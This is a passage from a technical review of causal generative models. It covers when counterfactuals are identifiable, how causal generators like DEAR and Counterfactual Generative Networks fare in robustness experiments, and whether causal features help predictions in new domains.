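An assumption about the mechanism can remove the ambiguity. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data determine every counterfactual for Y under four conditions:

- The causal graph is correct.
- The causes of Y are independent of its noise term, so there are no hidden common causes.
- Y is a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.
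- Y always increases with its noise term, or always decreases with it, whatever the values of its causes.

They credit Lu and colleagues with an earlier proof. Under these conditions, a case keeps its rank when its causes change. If F_x is the cumulative distribution of Y among cases with X = x, the counterfactual outcome is

y′ = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y)).

The patient with an outcome of −0.2 is at the 80th percentile of untreated patients and would therefore be at the 80th percentile of treated ones, at 0.8. The second model gives a different answer because it reverses the ranks.

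Mechanisms with additive noise always satisfy the last condition, as does the equation for the brightness of the altered MNIST digits. Causal normalizing flows rely on the same property for each variable in a table. The condition is a strong assumption when applied to people. It would fail if a treatment helped the sickest patients so much that they overtook healthier ones, and a trial could not reveal that this had happened.

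Sometimes engineers have good reasons to accept the condition. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, considered how fast a piece of streamed video would have downloaded at a different quality setting. The noise is the capacity of the network connection, and more capacity always means a faster download. However, network conditions also affect the choice of quality, so quality and download speed have a hidden common cause. They proved that the counterfactual can still be recovered with an *instrumental variable* that affects the outcome only through X (here, the quality), is independent of the noise, takes at least as many values as X and influences X strongly. If a trial randomly assigns the software that chooses the quality, the assigned software is such a variable. In simulated sessions with known counterfactuals, their method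 had 10% of the squared error of a simulator that assumed quality had no effect on download speed.

### Why images are harder

The noise behind an image, such as handwriting style or a patient's anatomy, takes more than one number to describe. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman proved a negative result for such noise, again using a rotation.

Suppose a digit's style consists of slant and width, independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labelled cause is thickness. In the true model, thickening a digit changes neither slant nor width. A rival model rotates these two values by 90 degrees for thick digits before passing them to the decoder, so the value that sets a thin digit's slant sets a thick digit's width. Rotation does not change the distribution of the values, so both models generate the same distributions of thin and thick digits. But if a thin seven has a slant of 1 and a width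 of 0, thickening it leaves it slanted in the true model, while in the rival it becomes upright with a width of 1.

The result holds even with unlimited data, the correct graph, no hidden common causes and an invertible mechanism. The only exception is a mechanism whose output doesn't change when the noise rotates, and such a mechanism doesn't need two-dimensional noise. The rival model could rotate the style gradually as thickness increases, so requiring a smooth network would not exclude it.

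This matters for most of the image generators described earlier, because their noise has many dimensions. Even if a generator perfectly recovers the noise of the model it has learned, it still gives the wrong counterfactual if that model is wrong. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) surveyed such methods and found no guarantee of correct counterfactuals for neural mechanisms in general. Methods with invertible mechanisms have a guarantee only in particular settings.

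Checking whether an edit can be reversed is a common test, but it cannot detect the problem. *Causal-Adapter* uses this test and cautions that passing it does not guarantee identifiability. The rival model for the seven would pass perfectly, because making the digit thin again also undoes the rotation.

Additional assumptions can restore identifiability for images, as they did for single numbers. A theorem by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues covers invertible mechanisms with d-dimensional noise. It requires an observed variable Z that accounts for all the dependence between the causes and the noise, and the noise distribution must differ enough across at least d + 1 values of Z. These differences help because a rotation that preserves one distribution will generally not preserve the others. The team tested its method on ellipses, where the noise is the two axis lengths and the task is to draw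 the whole ellipse from one point. The average error was 1%, while two networks that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500%. However, for an image with a million pixels and as many noise terms, Z would need over a million values.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, and applies it to images through continuous-time flows. For single numbers, with the usual squared distance, optimal transport preserves ranks, so it extends the earlier condition to many dimensions. In the example of the seven, this criterion would select the model that leaves slant and width unchanged. Experiments in controlled cases with known counterfactuals confirm the theory. Applying it to real scans still requires justifying the assumption that disease changes anatomy with the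 least total movement.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that models that assume no hidden common causes can fail to estimate image counterfactuals. In its experiments, such models, including DEAR, made inconsistent edits.

### Extensions from 2026

The monotone condition fails in many physical systems. For example, the same small push can help open a door or hold it shut, depending on where the hand touches it. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) therefore allows the direction of the noise's effect to depend on the causes. Instead of monotonicity, it requires that each mechanism be invertible once its causes are fixed, and that the rule for translating one model's noise into that of any other model that fits the data be the same for all values of the causes. If both conditions hold, the models are *exogenously isomorphic* and agree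 on every counterfactual. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) also studies this notion of isomorphism.

Invertibility alone is not enough to determine counterfactuals. If the noise U is a standard Gaussian, Y = U and Y = sgn(X) · U generate the same data, where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. But they give opposite counterfactuals when X changes sign. The second condition is also demanding, because any mechanism with a cause and continuous noise has alternatives that generate the same data but give different counterfactuals. One can build them by reversing the ranks of the noise for only some values of the cause. The guarantee depends on a further restriction that excludes these alternatives.

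Tan and colleagues built a model with an adjustable direction and penalties that discourage unstable translations. On simulated mechanisms that switch direction at a threshold, its squared counterfactual error was 0.16, versus 0.73 for a monotone model. It also predicted success or failure correctly in every counterfactual test of a simulated door. In a pushing task where the direction seldom changed, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

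Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, use data from several environments instead. The coins illustrate why this can work. Suppose that in a second hospital U comes up 1 with probability 0.8, while the mechanism is unchanged. Under model A, 80% of patients recover with or without treatment. Under model B, 80% of untreated patients recover but only 20% of treated ones do, so the two models no longer fit the same data.

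Their theorem shows that, for continuous variables, a base environment and two others determine the graph, the mechanisms and the counterfactuals, however many variables there are. The mechanisms must be the same in every environment, the map from noise to data must be smooth and invertible, and there must be no hidden common causes or selection bias. The distribution of every noise term must also change between environments. This requirement conflicts with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that few things change at once, although pooling many environments into two groups may satisfy the requirement. Each variable in the theorem is a single number with its own noise term, so the theorem does not cover a whole image as one variable. The experiments use only synthetic data.

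*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing definition with a search over candidate estimators. The user specifies the candidates, a probability distribution over possible SCMs, a sample size, a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. A causal question counts as identifiable if some candidate answers it to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition covers small samples and mixtures of observational and experimental data for which no theorem exists, but the result depends on the chosen distribution over SCMs. For example, the coin question is identifiable at δ = 0.01 if model A has a 99% prior probability, but no estimator can do better than guess if the two models are equally probable.

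### When approximate counterfactuals are good enough

Many practitioners accept the negative result and proceed anyway. In *CEPAE*, Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026) estimate how a drug's sales would have developed if cheaper generic versions had not entered the market. They acknowledge that the true noise is not identifiable in general, and seek only a latent variable that is a useful proxy for it. Their training method encourages this variable to be independent of the generics' entry and of earlier sales. Independence is necessary but not enough to make the proxy accurate, since the rotated style in the example of the seven is also independent of thickness.

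Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also note that exact identifiability may be more than users need. For an approximate answer to be safe, however, they need a limit on the disagreement between models that the data cannot distinguish. For a trained model M, this is

max_M′ E[ D(y′_M, y′_M′) ],

where y′_M and y′_M′ are the two models' counterfactuals for the same case and D measures the difference that matters to the user. The maximum is over every model M′ that satisfies the stated assumptions and fits the data as well as M does. If the assumptions are correct, the true model is one of these, so the average error of M cannot exceed the maximum. A low reconstruction error or realistic images provide no such limit.

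To estimate it, they trained a second model to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. For the brightness of the MNIST digits, any difference made the fit worse, as the theorem for single numbers predicts. They also tested a two-dimensional outcome, scaled so that the average squared difference between an outcome and its true counterfactual was about 1. The two models' counterfactuals could differ by about 1 before the second model's fit got worse. In the worst case, then, the first model's counterfactuals were no better than assuming that the intervention changed nothing.

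The search may miss the worst rival and so understate the possible error. An average can also hide large errors for individual patients. Poinsot and colleagues describe a related algorithm for neural causal models, which trains one model to maximize the answer to a particular question and another to minimize it. If the two answers agree, the question is identifiable.

The limit can be much smaller for some questions than for others. A rival model that exchanges slant and width causes no error in predicting how bright the digit would be. For predictions of its shape, the error depends on the angle of rotation. If the digit's style is a distance r from the average, a rotation by θ moves it by 2r · sin(θ/2), which is 0.17r for 10 degrees and 1.41r for 90 degrees. A developer who could justify a maximum of 10 degrees would have a useful bound. The justification would have to come from knowledge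 of how people write, because the images contain no information about the angle.

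## Controlled experiments on robustness

A generative model with unreliable counterfactuals may still help a classifier ignore a misleading feature. Researchers have tested this by altering the data and measuring the effect, so they know exactly what changed, which is rarely true of data from a new hospital or camera. Causal models did well when a correlation from the training data no longer held, but had mixed results when noise, blur or fog degraded the images.

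### A misleading correlation with an open mouth

Shen and colleagues tested DEAR, whose prior distribution is an SCM, on a task they built from the CelebA photographs. A face got the label 1 if the person was young, female and wearing make-up, was not chubby, and had neither a receding hairline nor eye bags, and 0 otherwise. They arranged the training data so that the label agreed with an irrelevant attribute, an open mouth, in 80% of cases. In the test set, the two agreed in about half of cases.

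For the pendulum images, the task was to detect the 20% of pictures that the researchers had corrupted by drawing the shadow at random. The irrelevant attribute was a blue background, which agreed with the label equally often. In both tasks, the researchers trained a small network to predict the label from the output of DEAR's encoder. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and irrelevant attribute.

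| Method | Faces, worst group | Faces, average | Pendulum, worst group | Pendulum, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 82.1% | 60.5% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary training, also predicting the causal factors | 59.2% | 82.1% | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| Three VAEs with factor labels and independent latent variables | 60.5–64.9% | 79.5–81.6% | 20.8–44.1% | 84.3–87.0% |
| S-GraphVAE (factor labels and the true graph) | 50.5% | 76.0% | 54.4% | 87.6% |
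| DEAR, linear | 76.1% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DEAR, nonlinear | 77.0% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 93.2% |

The methods differ much more in worst-group accuracy than in average accuracy. On faces, nonlinear DEAR beats ordinary training by 1.5 points on average but by 18 in the worst group. On the pendulum images, a classifier that always answered "not corrupted" would score about 80% on average, if the test set has the same share of corrupted images, and zero in the worst group. One of the VAEs came fairly close to this, with 84.3% on average and 20.8% in the worst group.

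### What DEAR's advantage depends on

The extra labels alone do not explain the result, because ordinary training with the same labels gained almost nothing. Adding the true graph to a labelled VAE is not enough either. S-GraphVAE had both the labels and the graph, and its accuracy on the worst group of faces was about chance. However, S-GraphVAE is a weak baseline for faces. Shen and colleagues explain that it applies the SCM to its whole latent space, which must therefore stay small, and this makes complex images hard to represent.

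Having the correct causal arrows also seems to matter little. The linear version of DEAR that received only the causal ordering learned the false arrow from youth to gender, but reached 74.0% in the worst group of faces. This is 15 points above ordinary training with factor labels, while the version given the true graph was 17 points above it. Both versions have a prior that allows the factors to be correlated, which the three VAEs lack. The result therefore fits Shen and colleagues' theorem about independent priors better than the idea that knowing causal directions protects a classifier. A prior with correlated latent variables and no causal interpretation might do equally well, but the experiment did not include one.

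Unlike the VAEs, DEAR is trained adversarially, so the test also needed a version of DEAR with an independent prior. It should also have included methods designed for spurious correlations, such as IRM or giving more weight to rare combinations of label and attribute. The simplest missing baseline would predict the six attributes from the photograph and then apply the rule that defines the label. Since that rule does not involve the mouth, this classifier could ignore the mouth without an SCM.

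Learning to generate images may itself improve robustness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trained diffusion models without a causal graph to generate images of each class, then used them to classify each image by which class best accounted for it. The paper compared them with ordinary classifiers trained from scratch on the same data, and tuned every model without knowledge of the shift. On CelebA, gains in accuracy on unshifted data came with larger gains under the shift for the generative classifiers than for the ordinary ones. Generative training is not enough by itself, though, since the VAEs in Shen and colleagues' experiment also learned to generate images and did much worse than ordinary training on the pendulum task.

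DEAR can work with fewer labels than it had in the main comparison. With factor labels for only 10% of the training images, the nonlinear version still reached 70.4% in the worst group of faces and 73.9% in the worst group of pendulum images. All of these results come from tests with one correlation strength and one irrelevant attribute per data set.

### Recombining shape, texture and background

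A causal generator can also produce training images in which the misleading correlation is absent. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built one with a separate network for each of three parts of a picture: the object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape network outputs a mask m, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula then combines the mask with the texture f and the background b:

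x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Sauer and Geiger assumed a causal structure instead of learning one. In it, shape, texture and background each affect the image but not one another.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training works as follows:

1. All three networks receive the same class label and noise. Together they must reproduce the image that BigGAN, a pretrained generator, makes from that label and noise.
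2. An additional loss gives each network its role. The mask must be nearly black and white and cover between 10% and 90% of the picture. The texture must resemble a grid of patches cut from the object. The background must contain nothing that a pretrained object detector would pick out.
3. After training, each network can receive a different label. One of the resulting pictures has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background.

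With 1,000 classes, this allows a billion combinations. Sauer and Geiger call the images counterfactual, but they generate them from randomly sampled noise rather than noise inferred from a real photograph. The method therefore avoids the abduction step and its identifiability problems.

The experiments tested the method on three versions of the MNIST digits. In the training data, each digit had its own colour, its own pair of foreground and background colours, or its own pair of textures, depending on the version. In the test data, the colours and textures were random, so only the shape indicated the digit. Random guessing among the ten digits would give 10% accuracy.

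| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original images and those of an ordinary GAN | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

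Adding training images does not help if they repeat the correlation, as the ordinary GAN's images do. Recombined images remove it, but Sauer and Geiger also specified that shape determines the label, whereas IRM had to infer this from differences between environments. In a further experiment, they removed this advantage. They trained one classifier on shape, one on the digit's colour and one on the background colour, and measured each one's accuracy in environments where colour agreed with the label 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 85% for shape but rose from 82% to 90% for the background, so stability across environments identified shape as the cause. Choosing the most accurate classifier at 100% agreement would have selected the background instead.

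### Smaller gains on photographs

Sauer and Geiger trained an ImageNet classifier with three outputs, one each for shape, texture and background, and averaged them for the final answer. They tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary classifier had a shape bias of 21%, meaning it mostly followed texture. The shape output had a shape bias of 55% and the texture output 17%, so training on recombined images gave the developer some control over which feature each output used. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

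They also tested how much the classifier relied on backgrounds, using objects from nine broad classes.

| Training | Background from the same class | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and recombined images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |

The gap shrank by 4 points, mostly because accuracy fell by 2.8 points when the background matched the object. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points. A smaller gap shows that the classifier depends less on the background, but does not show that it makes fewer mistakes.

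Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the recombined images are not realistic enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet itself. Their method also needs images with one main object and a clear background. They note that medical images often lack this division, so a developer would have to split them into parts in a different way.

### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two student teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated these experiments for a reproducibility challenge. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, largely confirmed the digit results with the original pretrained generator, reaching 95.9% on coloured digits. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, reached 97.0% with the same generator but only 69.0% after training a new one with the published settings.

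Bagad and colleagues found a likely reason. During training, the masks for some digits often collapsed into a black disc with a white border. After they added a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the picture, accuracy with retrained generators averaged 89.8%. The benefit on coloured digits therefore seems real, but it depends on a generator that is easy to train badly.

Textured digits gave less consistent results. In Bagad and colleagues' experiment, the classifier scored 81.4% after training on recombined images alone and 62.8% after training on both recombined and real images. Ankit and colleagues found no such drop with the original generator. Their classifier scored 85.1% without real images and 88.4% with them.

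Neither team had the resources to train on the full ImageNet, so both used a version with about 35,000 training images. Bagad and colleagues again found that the shape output had a higher shape bias than the texture output, 49% against 21%. For Ankit and colleagues, the shape output's bias was 47%, no higher than the 48% of their baseline, an ordinary classifier. However, their three-output classifier was right on only 11% of ordinary test images, compared with 73% for the baseline. This suggests that training failed, so their experiment is weak evidence either way.

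Bagad and colleagues also tried three collections of unusual images that Sauer and Geiger had not used.

| Test images | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained with recombined images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 19.2% | 17.2% |

The classifier trained with recombined images did worse on all of them, including the repainted pictures, where attention to shape should help most. But it also did much worse on ordinary photographs, probably because the team had fine-tuned it on the small data set. Another classifier, fine-tuned on the same photographs without the recombined images, would have separated the effect of those images from the effect of fine-tuning. Without that comparison, the evidence for a benefit beyond changed textures and backgrounds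 is weak.

### When an effect of the label changes

The drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs reflects the earlier trade-off between predicting from causes alone and predicting from both causes and effects. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), an outcome Y equals log(1 + e^Z) plus noise, where Z is its cause, and an effect of Y equals Y plus more noise. Both noise terms have variance 1. The learner receives only the sum and the difference of the cause and the effect, so it must learn which combination of these inputs to rely on.

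From these equations, a predictor that uses only the cause always has a mean squared error of 1. The predictor that does best in training also uses the effect, and its error is 0.5 in training but rises to 2.5 if the effect's noise triples, 3.6 if the effect becomes −Y plus noise, and 6.6 if it becomes −2Y plus noise. If the effect changed to −Y plus noise in some cases and otherwise behaved as in training, the cause-only predictor would have the lower average error once the change affected more than about 16% of cases.

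The experiments with neural networks followed the same pattern. At every strength tested, the paper's robust training method had a lower error than ordinary training under all three changes, and a higher error when nothing changed.

Causal structure can also matter when a generator only supplies extra data for training such a predictor. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* gives an example. Suppose X is either h or −h with equal probability, where h is a tiny positive number, and Y is 1 when X is positive and −1 when it is negative. A generator that always produces X = 0 and picks Y at random is very close to the real distribution in the usual Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. But a predictor trained on its output cannot learn to predict Y from X, so its squared error is 1, while a predictor trained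 on real data could reach zero.

The paper proves that a stricter distance, which respects the causal graph, rules out such failures, and that its causal flow can make this distance as small as desired. Regression and portfolio selection worked better with data from this flow than with data from VAEs, ordinary flows or a nearest-neighbour method. The developer must supply the graph. The robustness guarantee also requires that the causes stay within the range of the training data and the mechanism for the target does not change.

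### Noise, blur and fog

*Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026), a workshop paper, is the first systematic comparison of causal generators with plain ones on degraded images. It compares CausalVAE and SCM-VAE with an ordinary VAE, and DEAR with BiGAN, a GAN that has an encoder. The researchers used the pendulum pictures and CelebA faces labelled for age, gender, baldness and beard. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, including random noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They then measured the FID between each model's reconstructions of the corrupted images and of the clean ones. A lower FID means that the corruption changed the output less.

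On the pendulum images, the plain VAE was more robust than CausalVAE under most corruptions, and BiGAN was more robust than DEAR. The exception was SCM-VAE, which did better than both the plain VAE and CausalVAE. On the face images, the causal models were generally more robust than the plain ones. These findings are preliminary. The paper presents them only in charts and doesn't include the results for diffusion models, which were left for the workshop.

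The score measures whether a model's output stays the same, not whether it is correct. A model that ignored its input and always produced the same set of pictures would have a perfect FID of zero. Finding out which model best recovers a scene through fog would require comparing each model's reconstruction of the foggy image with the original clear image.

### How arrows can amplify an error

Benhamza and colleagues explain their results partly by the causal graph. In CausalVAE, the causal variables are z = Pε, where ε is the noise inferred from the image and P = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹. Corruption changes the inferred noise, and P determines how much the causal variables change in response. P can magnify a change by at most a factor of λ₁, its largest singular value.

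In the pendulum graph, two causes each affect two properties of the shadow. Suppose all four arrows have strength w = 0.5 and corruption raises the noise term of each cause by 1. Each effect then rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The change in the noise has length √2 and the change in all four variables has length 2, so the layer magnifies the change by a factor of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

The worst case is slightly larger, because corruption can also push the effects' own noise terms in the same direction. If the noise of each cause changes by a and that of each effect by b, the causes change by a and the effects by b + 2wa. The matrix for this change has the rows (1, 0) and (2w, 1). Its two singular values multiply to 1 and their squares add up to 2 + 4w², which gives

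λ₁ = w + √(w² + 1).

At w = 0.5 this is 1.62. Benhamza and colleagues report 1.71 for the pendulum, which corresponds to a w of about 0.56 if all the arrows are equally strong.

They use λ₁ in a bound on the *robustness margin*. This is the size below which any change to the input image leaves the output within a distance r of the original output, with probability greater than p. If the encoder's standard deviations σ are the same for every image, the simpler of their two bounds is

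margin ≥ (1/b) · √( (1 − p) · r²/k² − 4‖σ‖² ).

Here b is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder's mean, and k is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in the noise. For a plain VAE, k is the decoder's Lipschitz constant a. A linear causal layer raises it to a · λ₁. If σ is close to zero, a λ₁ of 1.71 therefore reduces the guaranteed margin by 42%.

A linear causal layer cannot improve this bound by itself. With the variables in causal order, P is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and its singular values multiply to 1. The largest must be at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the graph has no arrows. Any improvement must come from another part of the model, such as the nonlinear function that SCM-VAE applies after the linear step, which can shrink differences. Benhamza and colleagues attribute SCM-VAE's better results to this function.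 CausalVAE's mask layer can also lower k, but the proof omits the noise term that this layer adds to each variable, so its constant for the layer may be too small.

### Why the bound does not settle the comparison

The bound guarantees a minimum margin, and the real margin may be much larger. Lipschitz constants describe the most sensitive point in the whole input space, which real images may never come near. A model with a weaker guarantee can therefore be more stable in practice. λ₁ was 1.71 for both the pendulum and the faces, so it cannot explain why the causal models did worse on one and better on the other. Benhamza and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' other Lipschitz constants, but report no values for them.

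The calculation does not apply to DEAR either. Its encoder infers the causal variables directly, and its generator turns them back into an image, so a reconstruction never passes through P. Yet DEAR was less robust than BiGAN on most pendulum corruptions, which suggests that something besides amplification along the arrows reduces robustness.

The theorem also assumes that the causal encoder receives the image's correct labels and that corrupting the image doesn't change them. If the experiments also supplied these labels, CausalVAE had reliable information about a degraded face that the plain VAE lacked. Testing a plain VAE with the same labels as an extra input would show how much this information matters.

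### Which interventions are most stable

An earlier study by the same team, *Counterfactual Robustness* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2025), corrupted images in the same 16 ways but had the models apply an intervention before generating the output. It compared CausalVAE, SCM-VAE and DEAR and included no plain models. DEAR was the most stable of the three. Low contrast did the most damage to the pendulum images and frost to the faces, while JPEG compression did the least damage to both.

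For the noise corruptions, the output was more stable when the intervention set an effect, such as the shadow's length, than when it set a cause, such as the pendulum's angle. The researchers attribute this to the arrows each intervention removes. Setting the shadow's length cuts two arrows and reduces λ₁ from 1.71 to 1.51, while setting the pendulum's angle cuts none because nothing in the graph affects it.

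To predict such reductions, they defined an *edge robustness score* for each arrow:

score(e) = Σ (v at the start of the path) · (u at its end) · (product of the strengths along it).

The sum runs over all paths that contain the arrow e, and v and u are the right and left singular vectors of P for λ₁. In the example with w = 0.5, each arrow has a score of 0.18, so cutting the two arrows into the shadow's length should lower λ₁ by 0.36. λ₁ actually falls by 0.20, from 1.62 to 1.41.

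The published figures show the same overestimate. For a graph in which gender and smiling affect the eyes and mouth, and an open mouth also affects the eyes, the scores predict a fall of 1.06 from setting the eyes and 0.68 from setting the mouth. The actual falls are 0.72 and 0.59. The scores still rank the two correctly, which is their intended use. In simulations with up to 20 variables, the average correlation between predicted and true values of λ₁ was at least 0.93.

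A ranking of λ₁ may still not explain the experimental results. Intervening on the pendulum's angle makes it constant, so errors in its inferred noise can no longer affect the image. The study's calculation only removes arrows, so it keeps this noise term. Without the term, λ₁ in the example with w = 0.5 is 1.41 whether the intervention sets a cause or an effect. The observed difference between the two kinds of intervention may therefore come from the decoder, or from how the researchers scaled each FID by the share of the picture the variable occupies.

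### What the graph leaves out

DEAR did better than ordinary classifiers when the pendulum's background colour became misleading, but worse than BiGAN when noise or blur degraded the images. In the classification task, the label depended only on the variables in the causal graph, which did not include the background. An encoder that separated the causal variables from everything else therefore let the classifier ignore the background. Noise, blur and fog affect how a scene is turned into pixels, and the arrows between the causal variables do not describe that step.

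Benhamza and colleagues likewise note that only some of their corruptions resemble interventions on a causal model. The two experiments are also harder to compare directly because they measured different things. A reconstruction can change a lot while the pendulum's angle remains easy to read from the latent variables. Testing DEAR's classifier on foggy images would show whether the instability affects its decisions.

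A developer who expects fog could add visibility to the graph as another cause of the image and include labelled foggy pictures in the training data. An ordinary classifier would probably benefit from those pictures too, so a fair test of the graph would require training both models on the same pictures.

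## Tests on data from new places, populations and scanners

Distribution shifts also arise naturally, for example when a model trained on data from one state or hospital is used in another. Most studies of these shifts test classifiers and involve no generator. They bear on causal generative models indirectly, by testing whether relying on stable relations, or on the causes of an outcome, improves predictions in a new place. Evidence from medical imaging is more direct, because researchers have used causal generators to train and audit classifiers of real scans.

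### Invariance methods on image benchmarks

*Domain generalization* means learning from several sources of data, called domains, and then predicting on data from a domain not used in training. IRM is one of many algorithms for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ordinary training, on seven image collections under identical conditions. Some collections mix photographs with cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and one contains pictures of wild animals. On average, ordinary training classified 67.0% of images from the unseen domain correctly, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than earlier studies, and tuned carefully.

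These results seem to conflict with IRM's success on Colored MNIST, which was one of the seven collections. Accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose a method's settings, since a developer has no data from the test domain to tune on. The table gives accuracies for three ways of choosing settings. The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three test environments, so they differ from those Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

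| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven collections, ordinary training | All seven collections, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

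IRM had a clear advantage on the digits only when its settings were chosen using labelled test data. With those settings, the digits gave it a small lead over ordinary training in the overall average, although it was 1.8 points behind on the other six collections.

A later comparison on five of the collections, in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), gave a similar ranking, with 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM. The paper's own method did better than ordinary training, but the paper warns that comparing methods only by average performance can mislead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether the collections were realistic, because a developer who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some cartoons. They suggested testing on medical images from different hospitals instead.

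### Causes as predictors in 16 tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied the choice of features rather than algorithms. They collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. One task is to predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000, with models trained on some regions of the United States and tested on others. Another is to predict a diabetes diagnosis, where the domains are racial groups.

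The researchers sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They classed a feature as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A larger *arguably causal* set added features that could plausibly be causes, including some that the outcome might also affect. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was classed as *anti-causal*, meaning an effect of diabetes. Few features counted as causal: 4 of 23 for income, 4 of 25 for diabetes, and 5 of 7,491 for the length of a stay in intensive care.

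In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. When the domain changed, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than that of models with all features in seven tasks. It fell less in only one, hospital mortality, where the causal model again predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

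*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of these tasks with the same groups of features. The table gives the average accuracy of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Features | Familiar domains | New domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

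Nearly all of the loss comes from restricting the model to the near-certain causes. Leaving out only the features that are implausible causes lowered performance by 0.3 points, and a neural network in the same comparison did slightly better without them (73.8% against 73.3%). These averages are therefore strong evidence against using only a short list of causes, but almost none for adding features that are clearly not causes.

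Nastl and Hardt also tested anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, in five tasks. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. In two tasks, however, models that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new domain.

Mistakes in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the main result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a pupil at a new school would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested. This skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

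Methods that look for causal structure in the data did not help either. On the eight tasks with suitable training data, IRM and four other causally motivated methods never did better than ordinary models using the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer a causal graph often found no causes. One classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. In a preliminary test, another found only one cause, being born in South Dakota.

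### Why the chosen causes were not stable

The theorem in favour of causal predictors assumes that the outcome's own mechanism stays the same and that the model can use all of the outcome's direct causes. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks do not meet these conditions. They use plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to show that many of the chosen causes changed their relation to the outcome between domains. This relation changed a great deal for place of birth and race in the income task, and for age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the public health insurance task. It hardly changed for many features outside the causal sets.

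Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or there were unmeasured common causes. A third possibility is that one cause of the outcome became more common, which can change another cause's relation to the outcome even when the mechanism stays the same. Their reply examines only three tasks, chosen because they had the largest gaps between the two kinds of model.

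To show when causal features would win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·bᵀr + noise,

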